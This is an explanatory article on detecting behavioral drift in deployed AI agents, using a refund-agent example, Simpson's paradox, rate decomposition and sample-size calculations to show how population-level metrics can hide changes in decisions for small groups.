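# Detecting behavioral drift in deployed AI agents that population-level metrics conceal

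## What a deployed agent's decision policy is and how operators watch it

Behavioral drift in a deployed AI agent is a change over time in how the agent makes decisions, not in the cases it receives. Companies that run agents mostly monitor them through population-level metrics, which are single numbers computed over all cases, such as overall accuracy, approval rate or average user rating. These numbers can stay level or improve while the agent treats some people quite differently from before. Gains in one group may offset losses in another, or the affected group may be too small to noticeably affect the overall number. This effect is closely related to Simpson's paradox. Some operators have described real faults that their own measurements missed. The methods for finding hidden changes come from machine-learning monitoring, fairness auditing and recent work on language models.

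### The agent and its policy

There is no settled definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The working definitions still overlap a good deal. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a public survey of 30 agents, lists autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the world through tools, and the ability to handle vague instructions. In most accounts, an agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using instructions, tools and some form of memory. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes those steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. It also stresses that an agent's behavior depends on its instructions, guardrails, tools and environment as well as on the model.

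An online shop might use an agent to approve or refuse refund claims. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the date with the return rules and perhaps asks for a photograph. Then it pays, refuses, or passes the claim to an employee. The full sequence of steps, tool calls and messages is the agent's trajectory. Agents this confined are fairly typical. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents for real users, and 16 of them use structured workflows in which people set the order of the tasks beforehand. One of those agents processes insurance approvals by checking coverage, then medical necessity, then risk.

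The agent's decision policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what it does in a given situation. Some of the refund agent's policy is written down, such as refusing refunds after 30 days, but the model learned the rest, including how blurry a photograph it will accept. An operator therefore cannot read the whole policy and has to infer it from the agent's decisions.

Language models also answer partly at random, so we can treat the policy as a set of probabilities. Write $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the agent takes decision $a$ on claim $x$. If the agent would approve the cracked-lamp claim 95 times in 100 in March and 80 times in 100 in June, its policy has drifted. A single refusal in June is weak evidence of drift, because the agent could also have refused the claim in March.

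### What can change the policy without an announcement

The shop's staff control only part of what shapes these probabilities. The effects in the table are invented illustrations.

| What changes | Who usually changes it | Possible effect on refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's provider, by further training or by compressing the model | The agent demands stronger proof of damage |
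| System prompt (standing instructions) | The shop, or a provider that adds its own | A new line about fraud makes the agent refuse more first-time customers |
| Reasoning settings | Either | With less room to reason, the agent skips an exception in the rules |
| Tools | The shop, or the owner of the tool | The order lookup stops returning delivery notes |
| Memory | The agent, as it works | A stored shortcut replaces a proper check |
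| Reference documents | Whoever edits them | The agent applies an outdated return rule |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider | Borderline claims tip the other way |

Providers announce only some changes to their models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers publish. Eight keep release notes, but at most four document changes in the behavior of models that customers already use. DeepSeek served its models to developers under the same name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

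*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, where a different model is served under the old name. In both cases the customer sends requests to the same name, and nothing in the reply reveals the change. All nine providers offer dated or otherwise versioned names, which give customers who use them some protection against a swapped model. But Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the system behind a name is the one the provider evaluated.

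*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how often the systems underneath agents change. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely next word fragments, and flagged a change when one day's probabilities differed sharply from the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, while 34 concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and which a customer might expect to be the most stable.

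Each of these 37 events could have caused behavioral drift, but none is a confirmed case of it. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software, and a shift in what follows the letter "x" may not change any refund decisions. The method also misses some changes. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so smaller shifts went uncounted, and the method did not cover changes to the shop's own prompt or tools.

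Those local changes matter at least as much. In interviews by Pan and colleagues, long prompts had often grown gradually as teams added guardrails and exceptions. One team kept an old model running beside the new one because an upgrade can break a workflow that people had tuned to the old model's behavior. Memory can also change without any human edit. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that repeatedly summarizes its own notes loses detail each time, and an agent can also store a clumsy workaround and keep using it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that editing a reference document can also change behavior without any change to the application's code.

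### Three things that all get called drift

The word "drift" is older than language-model agents, and its older meanings concern the world around a model. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a standard review, starts from the joint probability of a case $x$ and its right answer $y$ at time $t$, and splits it in two:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$$

A change in $P_t(x)$ means that the mix of cases has changed. For example, more refund claims concern unwanted gifts after the holidays. A change in $P_t(y \mid x)$ means that the same case now has a different right answer. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, a claim on day 45 that should have been refused should now be refunded. The review calls both changes concept drift, but many engineers call the first "data drift" and use "concept drift" only for the second.

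Neither term covers a change in the agent. For that the formula needs a third factor, the policy $\pi_t(a \mid x)$. Suppose the provider updates the model and the agent starts to refuse claims that come without a photograph, though the claims and the rules are what they were. Only this is behavioral drift. Overall accuracy depends on all three factors at once. If the agent's information about the right answer comes only from the claim and its records, accuracy at time $t$ is

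$$A_t = \sum_x P_t(x) \sum_y P_t(y \mid x)\,\pi_t(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent picks the right answer $y$. When $A_t$ moves, the number alone does not identify the factor responsible. When it stays flat, the policy may have moved all the same.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A shop that sees more refusals might rewrite its prompt when the cause is a wave of fraudulent claims, or wait for a seasonal wave to pass when the cause is a new model version. Behavioral drift is also not always a fault. When the return period changes to 60 days, the agent's decisions should change too, and an agent that keeps following its old policy gets worse without drifting.

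*Agent Drift* (2026) uses "drift" in another sense, for agents that deteriorate during long interactions as old material fills the model's context and its own outputs return as inputs. If the refund agent is careless in the fortieth message of a conversation, and was equally careless there last month, its policy has not changed over time, and conversation length is one more feature of the case. But memory that persists from one claim to the next counts as part of the agent, because it changes how the agent handles new customers.

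### What operators measure

*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that commercial monitoring platforms record trajectory logs, computing costs, latency (how long the agent takes), automated quality grades, usage and user feedback. Operators commonly add the success rate (the share of tasks the agent completes) and the escalation rate (the share it hands to a person). They then compare a current window (the most recent days or weeks) with a reference window (an earlier period they take as normal).

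Amazon Web Services' guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises using two to four weeks of data for the first baseline and updating it regularly, since a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. This is reasonable, but a baseline that moves can hide slow drift. If the approval rate for one kind of claim falls by half a percentage point a week, it will be ten points lower after twenty weeks, but comparing each week with the one before will only ever show a half-point change.

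The usual metrics are also bad at detecting wrongful refusals. A wrongful refusal takes no longer than a correct one, so latency doesn't change. It counts as a success if the operator defines success as closing the claim. Wrongful refusals do affect user ratings, but customers are likely to rate an approval above a refusal whether or not they deserved the money, so ratings can rise as an agent becomes too generous.

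There is little evidence on how widely operators go beyond such numbers. The most detailed source is the survey by Pan and colleagues. It had 306 respondents, 86 of whom reported on agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those, 74% use human review, 52% use a judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs) and 42% use fixed rules. In the separate interviews, 15 of 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, in which the operator gives two versions to two groups of users and compares the results, usually as averages.

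The sample is skewed towards the researchers' professional networks and the Americas, and the researchers present the figures as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. The question also covered evaluation in general, so the 74% does not measure the share of operators who regularly review live decisions. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of teams at Microsoft with bleaker findings, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Many of those teams had no effective way to evaluate models with variable outputs beyond basic health checks.

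Human review may be enough to catch a single bad decision, but an employee who sees one refund claim at a time can't see drift across many claims. If the agent used to refuse a fifth of the claims written in Portuguese and now refuses a third, each refusal can still look defensible by itself.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories, from security to large-scale social effects. Behavioral drift falls mostly under "functionality", which covers whether a system still works as intended. Practitioners in that category reported trouble setting baselines, choosing the thresholds that should trigger a review, and detecting drift at all. One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report does not count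 how many operators share these views, so it supports the claim that the problem is common knowledge among specialists, but not any claim about how often it occurs.

Totals take few resources to collect and expose less about individuals, which helps explain why operators rely on them. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) recommends aggregate signals partly to protect privacy, and rules out user profiles and tracking individuals across sessions. A model provider may have no alternative to totals. Anthropic, for example, reports that it cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into sessions. It also warns that its reassuring averages can obscure riskier and more autonomous deployments.

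### Late answers and judge models

To know whether the refund agent decides well, the shop needs the correct answer for each claim, and it often never gets one. A customer who is refused a refund for a cracked lamp may shop elsewhere without complaining. A fraudulent claim that the agent approved looks like any other approval until an auditor finds it, months later if ever. The insurance agent in the study by Pan and colleagues gets its feedback through financial losses and delayed approvals for patients. Coding agents are an exception, because a program passes or fails its tests within minutes. Rao and colleagues quote a description of true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The operator therefore cannot compute accuracy during the weeks when an early warning would be most useful.

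Judge models fill part of the gap. A judge can read every trajectory on the day it happens and grade whether the agent applied the return rules, asked for the right evidence and explained its decision. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have the judge attach a confidence score to each response. Experts then review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. This saves expert time, but experts may see few cases from small groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 weekly claims are in Portuguese and the judge gives all 100 high confidence scores. If experts review a 2% sample of high-confidence cases, they would see about two Portuguese claims a week.

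A judge also has limits that no sampling scheme removes. It grades only the record, so it can confirm that a refusal follows from the photograph but not that the lamp was whole when the courier left it. The judge is also a language model, subject to every cause of change in the table above, so its grades may shift even when the agent hasn't changed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a record of failures in one production agent, describes a daily judge that caught real regressions, including a fabrication. The judge also had two bugs of its own, one of which made it report that a text was cut off when it wasn't. The paper cites research in which strong judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. That figure is also a population-level metric, so a judge could reach it while misreading most claims in one language.

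### Three approaches to finding a hidden change

Per-decision checks evaluate each decision on its own, using written rules, a human reviewer or a judge model. They can catch an error the day it occurs, but they need a standard for what counts as correct in each case.

Per-slice checks group cases into slices by a recorded property, such as language, customer type or session length, and compare each slice's numbers between the reference window and the current window. They can reveal changes that don't show up in the total, if someone recorded the right property and the slice has enough cases.

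In a counterfactual test, the operator changes one thing about a case, such as the customer's language or the version of the model, and holds the rest fixed to see what the agent would have decided. These tests come closest to isolating the agent's policy, but the operator must be able to rerun the agent under controlled conditions.

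## How an average can stand still while decisions change

Any rate computed over all cases is a weighted average of the rates in its slices. If slice $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the cases and has the rate $r_k$, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_k s_k r_k$$

The shares $s_k$ are the input mix. The formula holds for any average, such as an approval rate or accuracy, as long as every case falls in exactly one slice. A given value of $R$ is therefore only one constraint on all the shares and rates. With twenty slices and a fixed input mix, nineteen rates could change and a change in the twentieth could still return $R$ to its original value.

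### Opposite changes in two groups

Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 claims a week, 8,000 in English and 2,000 in other languages. In the reference window, it approves 60% of each group. Then the provider updates the model, and the agent starts treating the two groups differently, though the kinds of claims haven't changed.

| Claims | Number per week | Approved before | Approved after | Difference |
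|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 5,200 (65%) | +400 |
| Other languages | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 800 (40%) | −400 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 6,000 (60%) | 0 |

A 5-point gain in the English slice offsets a 20-point loss in the other slice because the English slice is four times as large. If $s$ is a slice's share of the total and $d$ is the change in its rate, the changes in two slices cancel when $s_1 d_1 = -s_2 d_2$. The smaller a slice is, the larger the drop in its rate that a small gain elsewhere can offset.

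Changes would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but an operator can miss them even when they don't. If approvals in English had risen to only 64%, the overall approval rate would have fallen to 59.2%, which most people would take for normal weekly variation.

*The Neighbour's Label* (2026) reports this kind of cancellation in programs that predict what kind of move comes next in a dialogue. It separates continuations, where the next move is the same kind as the last, from transitions, where the kind changes. When a simple word-based classifier could learn from other turns of the same dialogue, its results for the two groups moved in opposite directions in all three collections of dialogues. The pooled change was negative in two collections and positive in the third. The paper compares two test setups rather than two dates, but opposing changes offset each other in an average in the same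 way.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to drift because it compares language models before and after a change. It tests whether extra training to reduce one kind of bias makes other biases worse. The pooled analysis showed no such spillover, but the breakdown by context showed significant deterioration on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability when the question was ambiguous. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. Strictly, that term requires every slice to move against the total, which cannot happen if the same questions are used before and after. Offsetting gains in other contexts, or the small weight of the affected ones, would be enough to explain the pooled result.

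### A better mix can outweigh worse decisions

In the refund example, the groups moved in opposite directions. An average can also rise while performance falls in every group, if the mix of inputs changes at the same time. Suppose half of the shop's claims are easy, such as a parcel that the courier recorded as lost, and half are hard, such as a dispute over a scratch. Some months later, the agent has become worse at both, but the courier is losing many more parcels, so easy claims make up a larger share of the total.

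| Claims | Share before | Correct before | Share after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 92% | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 50% | 54% | 20% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 73% | 100% | 82% |

The agent is now less accurate on both kinds of claim, but the dashboard shows a gain of nine points. A much smaller shift toward easy claims would also have hidden the loss. If 57.5% of claims had been easy, overall accuracy would have stayed at exactly 73%.

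An overall rate can hide a difference that appears in every subgroup, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described related effects in 1899 and 1903, and the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reprints Simpson's numbers. Of 40 treated patients, 20 recover, and of 12 untreated patients, 6 recover, so both groups have a 50% recovery rate. But treated patients recover more often among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (about 44% against 40%). The overall rates match because the treated group has a larger share of women, who recover less often than men with or without the treatment.

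A reversal needs two things. First, the input mix must differ between the reference window and today. In the example, accuracy would have fallen to 70% if half of the claims had still been easy. Second, the agent's best slice rate today must be higher than its worst slice rate in the reference window, because a total always lies between its lowest and highest slice rates. The example meets this condition, since the agent now decides 90% of easy claims correctly and decided 54% of hard claims correctly in the reference window.

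In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at most about 3% of randomly generated tables show a full reversal. That low rate isn't very reassuring for an operator who records dozens of properties, because each property is another way to divide the cases.

A shift in the mix can also cause a false alarm. The encyclopedia gives an example from baseball, where batters seem to strike out more often than they used to. They have improved against difficult pitches and are as good as before against easier ones, but pitchers now throw more of the difficult ones. Similarly, an agent that receives harder claims each month could seem to be getting worse.

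### Separating the mix from the decisions

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method in 1955 for splitting a difference between two rates into these two parts. In the form that Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, give for a single property, with 1 for the reference window and 2 for the current window, it is

$$R_2 - R_1 = \sum_k (s_{k,2} - s_{k,1})\,\frac{r_{k,1} + r_{k,2}}{2} \;+\; \sum_k \frac{s_{k,1} + s_{k,2}}{2}\,(r_{k,2} - r_{k,1})$$

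The sum on the left measures the effect of the input mix, with each slice's rate held at its average over the two windows. The sum on the right measures the effect of changes within slices, with each share held at its average. For the easy and hard claims this gives, in percentage points,

$$\text{mix: } 0.3 \times 91 - 0.3 \times 52 = +11.7$$

$$\text{within slices: } 0.65 \times (-2) + 0.35 \times (-4) = -2.7$$

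Together they make up the nine-point rise. The agent's own contribution is the −2.7.

That figure depends somewhat on the choice of weights. The loss within slices is 3.0 points with the old shares and 2.4 with the new ones, and Kitagawa's formula takes the average. Kitagawa also offered a version with three parts. With the old shares and old rates as the standard, it splits the change in the example into +11.4 points for the mix, −3.0 within slices and +0.6 for the interaction of the two. The agent got worse under all these versions. When some slices gain and others lose, the choice of version can change whether the agent appears to have got better or worse, so it is safer to fix the weights before looking at the result.

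The method needs only shares and rates, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, so an operator can use it without keeping records of individuals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends it to any number of properties and populations. The manual also warns against confusing the method with a search for predictors. Race may strongly predict who is poor, yet a change in the racial mix may explain little of the change in poverty between two years. Similarly, language could be the best predictor of a refusal even if changes in the mix of languages contribute nothing to a rise in refusals.

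Changes in different slices can still cancel in Kitagawa's split. For the English and other-language claims, the mix term is zero, and the within-slice total is also zero because the +4 and −4 point changes cancel. The operator therefore has to look at each slice's term separately. Even a change within a slice doesn't prove behavioral drift. The hard claims may have become harder, which is a change of mix at a finer level, or the shop may have changed its return rules.

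### Small groups barely move the total

A slice doesn't need an opposing slice to escape notice. If a slice has share $s$ and its rate changes by $d$ while everything else stays the same, the total changes by

$$\Delta R = s \cdot d$$

If the approval rate for the 100 Portuguese claims, 1% of the week's total, falls from 60% to 40%, twenty more customers a week get a refusal. The overall approval rate falls by 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 points, from 60% to 59.8%. Chance alone typically moves an approval rate over 10,000 claims by about half a point.

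The formula also shows how much a slice can change without the change showing in the total. To move the total by one point, a slice with 20% of the cases has to change by 5 points, a slice with 5% by 20 points, and a slice with 1% by 100 points. A slice with half a percent of the cases can't move the total by a point even if every decision in it flips. If the shop sets its alarm at a two-point change in the total, the agent could switch from approving every Portuguese claim to refusing every one without triggering the alarm.

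More traffic makes the total steadier from week to week, so a 0.2-point change would be easier to distinguish from chance. But a mild shift in the input mix or a public holiday could explain a change that small equally well. Averaging over more products or countries dilutes the slice further.

### Cases that trade places

Even if the operator checks every slice and finds that accuracy is unchanged in each one, individual decisions may still have changed. If the new version gets some claims wrong that the old one got right, and an equal number right that the old one got wrong, accuracy stays the same. A case that goes from right to wrong is called a negative flip, and the share of cases that switch in either direction is called churn.

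The largest churn that can hide behind a level accuracy follows from counting. Let accuracy be $a$ for both versions. The cases that turn wrong must come from the share $a$ that was right, and the cases that turn right must come from the share $1-a$ that was wrong. With no net change the two flows are equal, so neither can exceed the smaller of $a$ and $1-a$:

$$\text{churn} \le 2\min(a,\, 1-a)$$

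If accuracy stays at 90%, up to 20% of cases can still switch between right and wrong. In a week of 10,000 claims, the new version could correct all 1,000 of the old version's errors and make 1,000 errors on claims the old version got right. The limit is 2% at 99% accuracy, 80% at 60%, and 100% at 50%. The same arithmetic applies to approvals. If the approval rate stays at 60%, up to 80% of claims could get the opposite decision.

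Churn can also occur when accuracy improves. If accuracy rises from $a_1$ to $a_2$, the share of negative flips can be as high as the smaller of $a_1$ and $1-a_2$. For example, if an agent goes from 90% to 92% correct, its errors on the remaining 8% of cases could all affect customers whom the old version treated correctly.

These figures are upper limits, and an ordinary update will usually stay well below them. Still, the effect occurs in practice. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that irrelevant text flipped some predictions in each direction while accuracy barely changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports mismatches of up to 23.12% between answers to reworded questions where accuracy was identical.

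No way of grouping cases by their recorded properties is guaranteed to expose this kind of change, because opposite changes in decisions can cancel out within every group. To detect it reliably, an operator needs both versions' decisions on the same cases.

### Steps that offset each other

A change at one step of the agent's trajectory can also offset a change at another. Suppose the refund agent first judges whether the customer's evidence is good enough and then decides whether the claim falls within the rules. It used to accept the evidence in 80% of claims and approve 60% of those, so it approved 48% of all claims. Now it accepts the evidence in 60% of claims and approves 80% of those, which is still 48% of all claims. The agent has become stricter about evidence and more lenient about the rules. Customers whose evidence it now rejects don't benefit from that leniency, because their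 claims never reach the second step.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a real dispute of this form in *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982). Four Black employees of a state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years, then failed a written test they had to pass to keep the position. They sued, arguing that the test excluded Black candidates disproportionately and had no proven connection to the job. More than a year after they sued, and about a month before the trial, the state made its promotions from the list of those who had passed.

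| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Won promotion | 11 | 35 |
| Promotions as a share of those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% |
| Promotions as a share of all who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |

Black candidates passed the test at only 68% of the white rate, but the second step more than offset the gap. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion rests on the wording of the Civil Rights Act, which protects "any individual" from being deprived of opportunities. An employer does not remedy a wrong done to some members of a group by treating others well. The state still had to show that the test measured skills the job required.

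Justice Powell made a serious argument about measurement in his dissent. The plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone meant to discriminate against them personally. They relied on group figures from one step, so in fairness the state should have been able to answer with group figures for the whole process, which favored Black candidates. Most of the lower courts that had directly considered the question had taken the same view.

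*Teal* compares two groups at one time and settles a point of employment law. It doesn't establish that every operator must answer for every step. But for detecting drift, the majority's method of counting results at each step is more useful. If the agent starts to reject a third more photographs, its decision policy has changed, whether or not the final result is acceptable. Powell's argument is relevant to how the operator should respond.

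### Berkeley's admissions

In the cases so far the finer figures exposed a problem that the total concealed. Sometimes they dissolve one. In the autumn of 1973 the graduate programs of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, a gap much too large for chance. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures by department in a 1975 article in *Science*. Of 85 departments, four showed a significant bias against women and six a significant bias against men. These are the six largest:

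| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But just over half of the men, and only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page, recomputes the averages as if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Kitagawa's formula gives a similar result. It splits the men's lead of about 14 points into +17.7 points from where people applied and −3.5 points from the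 admission rates within departments.

Whether this clears the university depends on the question. If sex influences which department people apply to, it affects admission partly through that choice, and comparing within departments leaves that part out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the comparison on the ground that a charge of discrimination concerns the direct effect, meaning how a department treats a man and a woman who both apply to it. Someone asking why fewer women got a place would need the university-wide figure, which includes the whole effect.

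### When the slices mislead

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, argues that finer figures are not always better, and that the numbers alone are not enough to determine which figures to trust. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), he credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that opposite decisions can be right for the same table, depending on how the data came about.

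In the table of easy and hard claims, suppose nobody recorded which claims were easy, and the agent labels each claim itself as it works. Suppose too that the claims really come in three kinds, whose shares never change.

| Kind of claim | Share | Correct before | Correct after | Agent's label before | Agent's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 92% | 94% | Easy | Easy |
| Middling | 30% | 63% | 83% | Hard | Easy |
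| Tangled | 20% | 40% | 50% | Hard | Hard |

In this case, the agent has improved on all claims, but it has also started labeling the middling ones easy. Grouped by its labels, the results match those in the previous example: accuracy falls from 92% to 90% on easy claims and from 54% to 50% on hard ones, while overall accuracy rises from 73% to 82%. Here the overall rise reflects real improvement, and the declines within the two groups come from the relabeling.

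The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in American college admission tests. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score fell among students at every school grade from A+ to C, while the overall average rose from 501 to 516. Schools had become more generous with grades, so each group lost its best students to the group above. Someone who looked only at the groups would wrongly conclude that students were getting worse.

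Pearl's account explains when to trust the slices. He proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation must also make it more likely in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes. A drug that harms both men and women, for example, can't benefit people as a whole. A new courier's losses change the mix of easy and hard claims, but the agent's new version doesn't. So if the new version makes outcomes worse for both kinds of claim, it makes them worse overall, whatever the dashboard shows. The condition fails when the agent itself labels claims as easy or hard, because a new version can then change the size of each group.

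Pearl's back-door criterion is a two-part test for choosing a slicing property. First, the update must not affect the property. Second, slicing by the property must block every route by which some other factor influences both who gets the new version and how their claims turn out. For example, if the shop gave the new version to its business customers first, it should slice by customer type, because business claims may be easier to begin with. Language, order value and purchase history usually pass the first part, since they are fixed before the agent acts. Conversation length often fails it, because an agent that asks more questions makes conversations longer.

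Operators often divide cases into those the agent resolved and those it handed to an employee, but this division also fails this test. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 claims. It decides 700 clear ones, getting 95% right, and 200 borderline ones, getting 80% right. It hands the 100 hardest to employees, who get half of them right. An update then makes the agent more cautious, so it hands over the borderline claims as well, and employees also get 80% of those right.

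| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among claims the agent resolved | 91.7% of 900 | 95% of 700 |
| Correct among claims it escalated | 50% of 100 | 70% of 300 |
| Correct overall | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Both slices have improved, although no kind of claim gets better decisions than before. Accuracy on the borderline claims was below average for the group they left and above average for the group they joined, so moving them raised both averages. If the update also reduced the agent's accuracy on clear claims to 93%, accuracy would still rise in both slices, to 93% and 70%, but overall accuracy would fall to 86.1%. An operator who looked only at the slices would miss this loss.

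Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* explains how it can distort a quality measure in lung cancer surgery. When surgeons examine more lymph nodes, they find spread in patients they would otherwise have counted as free of it. Those patients move from the healthier group, where they were the worst cases, to the sicker group, where they are the best. This raises survival in both groups without benefiting any patient, and it does not change survival across all patients.

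Looking only at escalated claims can also mislead, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Suppose the agent escalates a claim if the item is expensive or the photograph is unclear, and that price and clarity are unrelated. Among the escalated claims, all the cheap items will have unclear photographs, while many of the expensive ones will have clear photographs. An analyst could wrongly conclude that customers take clearer photographs of expensive items, when the escalation rule created the pattern.

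Escalation is still informative. In the example, the escalation rate tripled from 10% to 30%, which is itself behavioral drift. The operator should treat escalation as part of the agent's behavior and compare its rate across slices that the agent cannot affect.

Some philosophers and statisticians dispute parts of Pearl's account. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, note that the paradox is just as surprising with red and blue marbles in two bags, where no causation is involved. They asked university students whether an inequality that holds in both parts must hold in the whole, and only 12% answered correctly. This dispute is about why people find the reversal strange, and the practical difficulty remains because an operator who wants to know whether an update did harm is asking a causal question.

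Splitting the data by more properties does not settle whether the operator should trust the coarser or the finer figures. Pearl constructs an example with five properties in which each additional one reverses the apparent effect, so the right answer alternates between the coarser and the finer figures. An operator who keeps adding properties until the agent looks better, or worse, will eventually get that result. The operator should choose the properties beforehand, using what is known about how claims reach the agent and which version handles them.

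## How many groups can be watched at once, and how soon a change is found

Even a well-chosen slice helps only if it has enough cases to distinguish a real change from random variation. The number needed depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (usually 5%), and on power, which is the chance of detecting a change of a given size (usually 80%).

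### One slice against the total

Suppose the refund agent decides 90% of claims correctly in every slice. After an update, it decides only 70% of the Portuguese claims correctly, and these make up 1% of the traffic. To compare an accuracy of $p_1$ in the reference window with $p_2$ in the current window, the shop needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

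cases in each window. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Dilution shrinks the 20-point fall to 0.2 points in the total, so the two calculations are

$$\text{total: } 7.84 \times \frac{0.0900 + 0.0916}{0.002^2} \approx 356{,}000$$

$$\text{slice: } 7.84 \times \frac{0.09 + 0.21}{0.20^2} \approx 59$$

At 10,000 claims a week, the shop would need 36 weeks of claims in each window to see the fall in the total. It collects 59 Portuguese claims in about four days, out of 5,900 claims overall. If it tested the total every week, each test would have about an 8% chance of raising an alarm, barely more than the 5% chance if the agent hadn't changed.

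The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless the operator knows the monitor's power. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends computing the power for the smallest change that matters in practice, and treating a negative result as uninformative if the power is below 80%. With 100 Portuguese claims in each window, the monitor would miss a fall from 90% to 80% about half the time.

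The same limits apply to studies of agents. *Capable but Careless* (2026) measures how often computer-use agents leak private information. It reports that its main study, with 117 cases, could detect differences as small as 11.7 percentage points at 80% power. Its deployment study, with 50 cases, could detect only differences of 17.2 points or more.

The formula is also least reliable for the smallest slices. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) simulated subgroups of 25 to 800 cases and compared actual detection rates with the predictions of a large-sample approximation. They differed by about 6 percentage points on average, and by less once subgroups reached about 200 cases. The study compared how well two models ranked patients rather than their accuracy, but 59 cases is few enough that an operator should check the formula's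 figure by simulation.

### Correcting for many slices

An operator who tests 1,000 slices at the 5% level should expect 50 false alarms when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or below. For 1,000 slices, each test then runs at 0.005%, and 4.06 replaces 1.96 in the formula:

$$(4.06 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.09 + 0.21}{0.20^2} \approx 180$$

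The shop now needs 180 Portuguese claims per window, or 18,000 decisions. This is about three times as many as a single test needs, for a thousand times as many slices. The size of the change matters much more than the number of slices, as these approximate numbers of slice cases per window show.

| Fall in accuracy | One slice tested | 20 slices tested | 1,000 slices tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 112 | 180 |
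| 90% to 80% | 200 | 370 | 600 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 1,300 | 2,090 |

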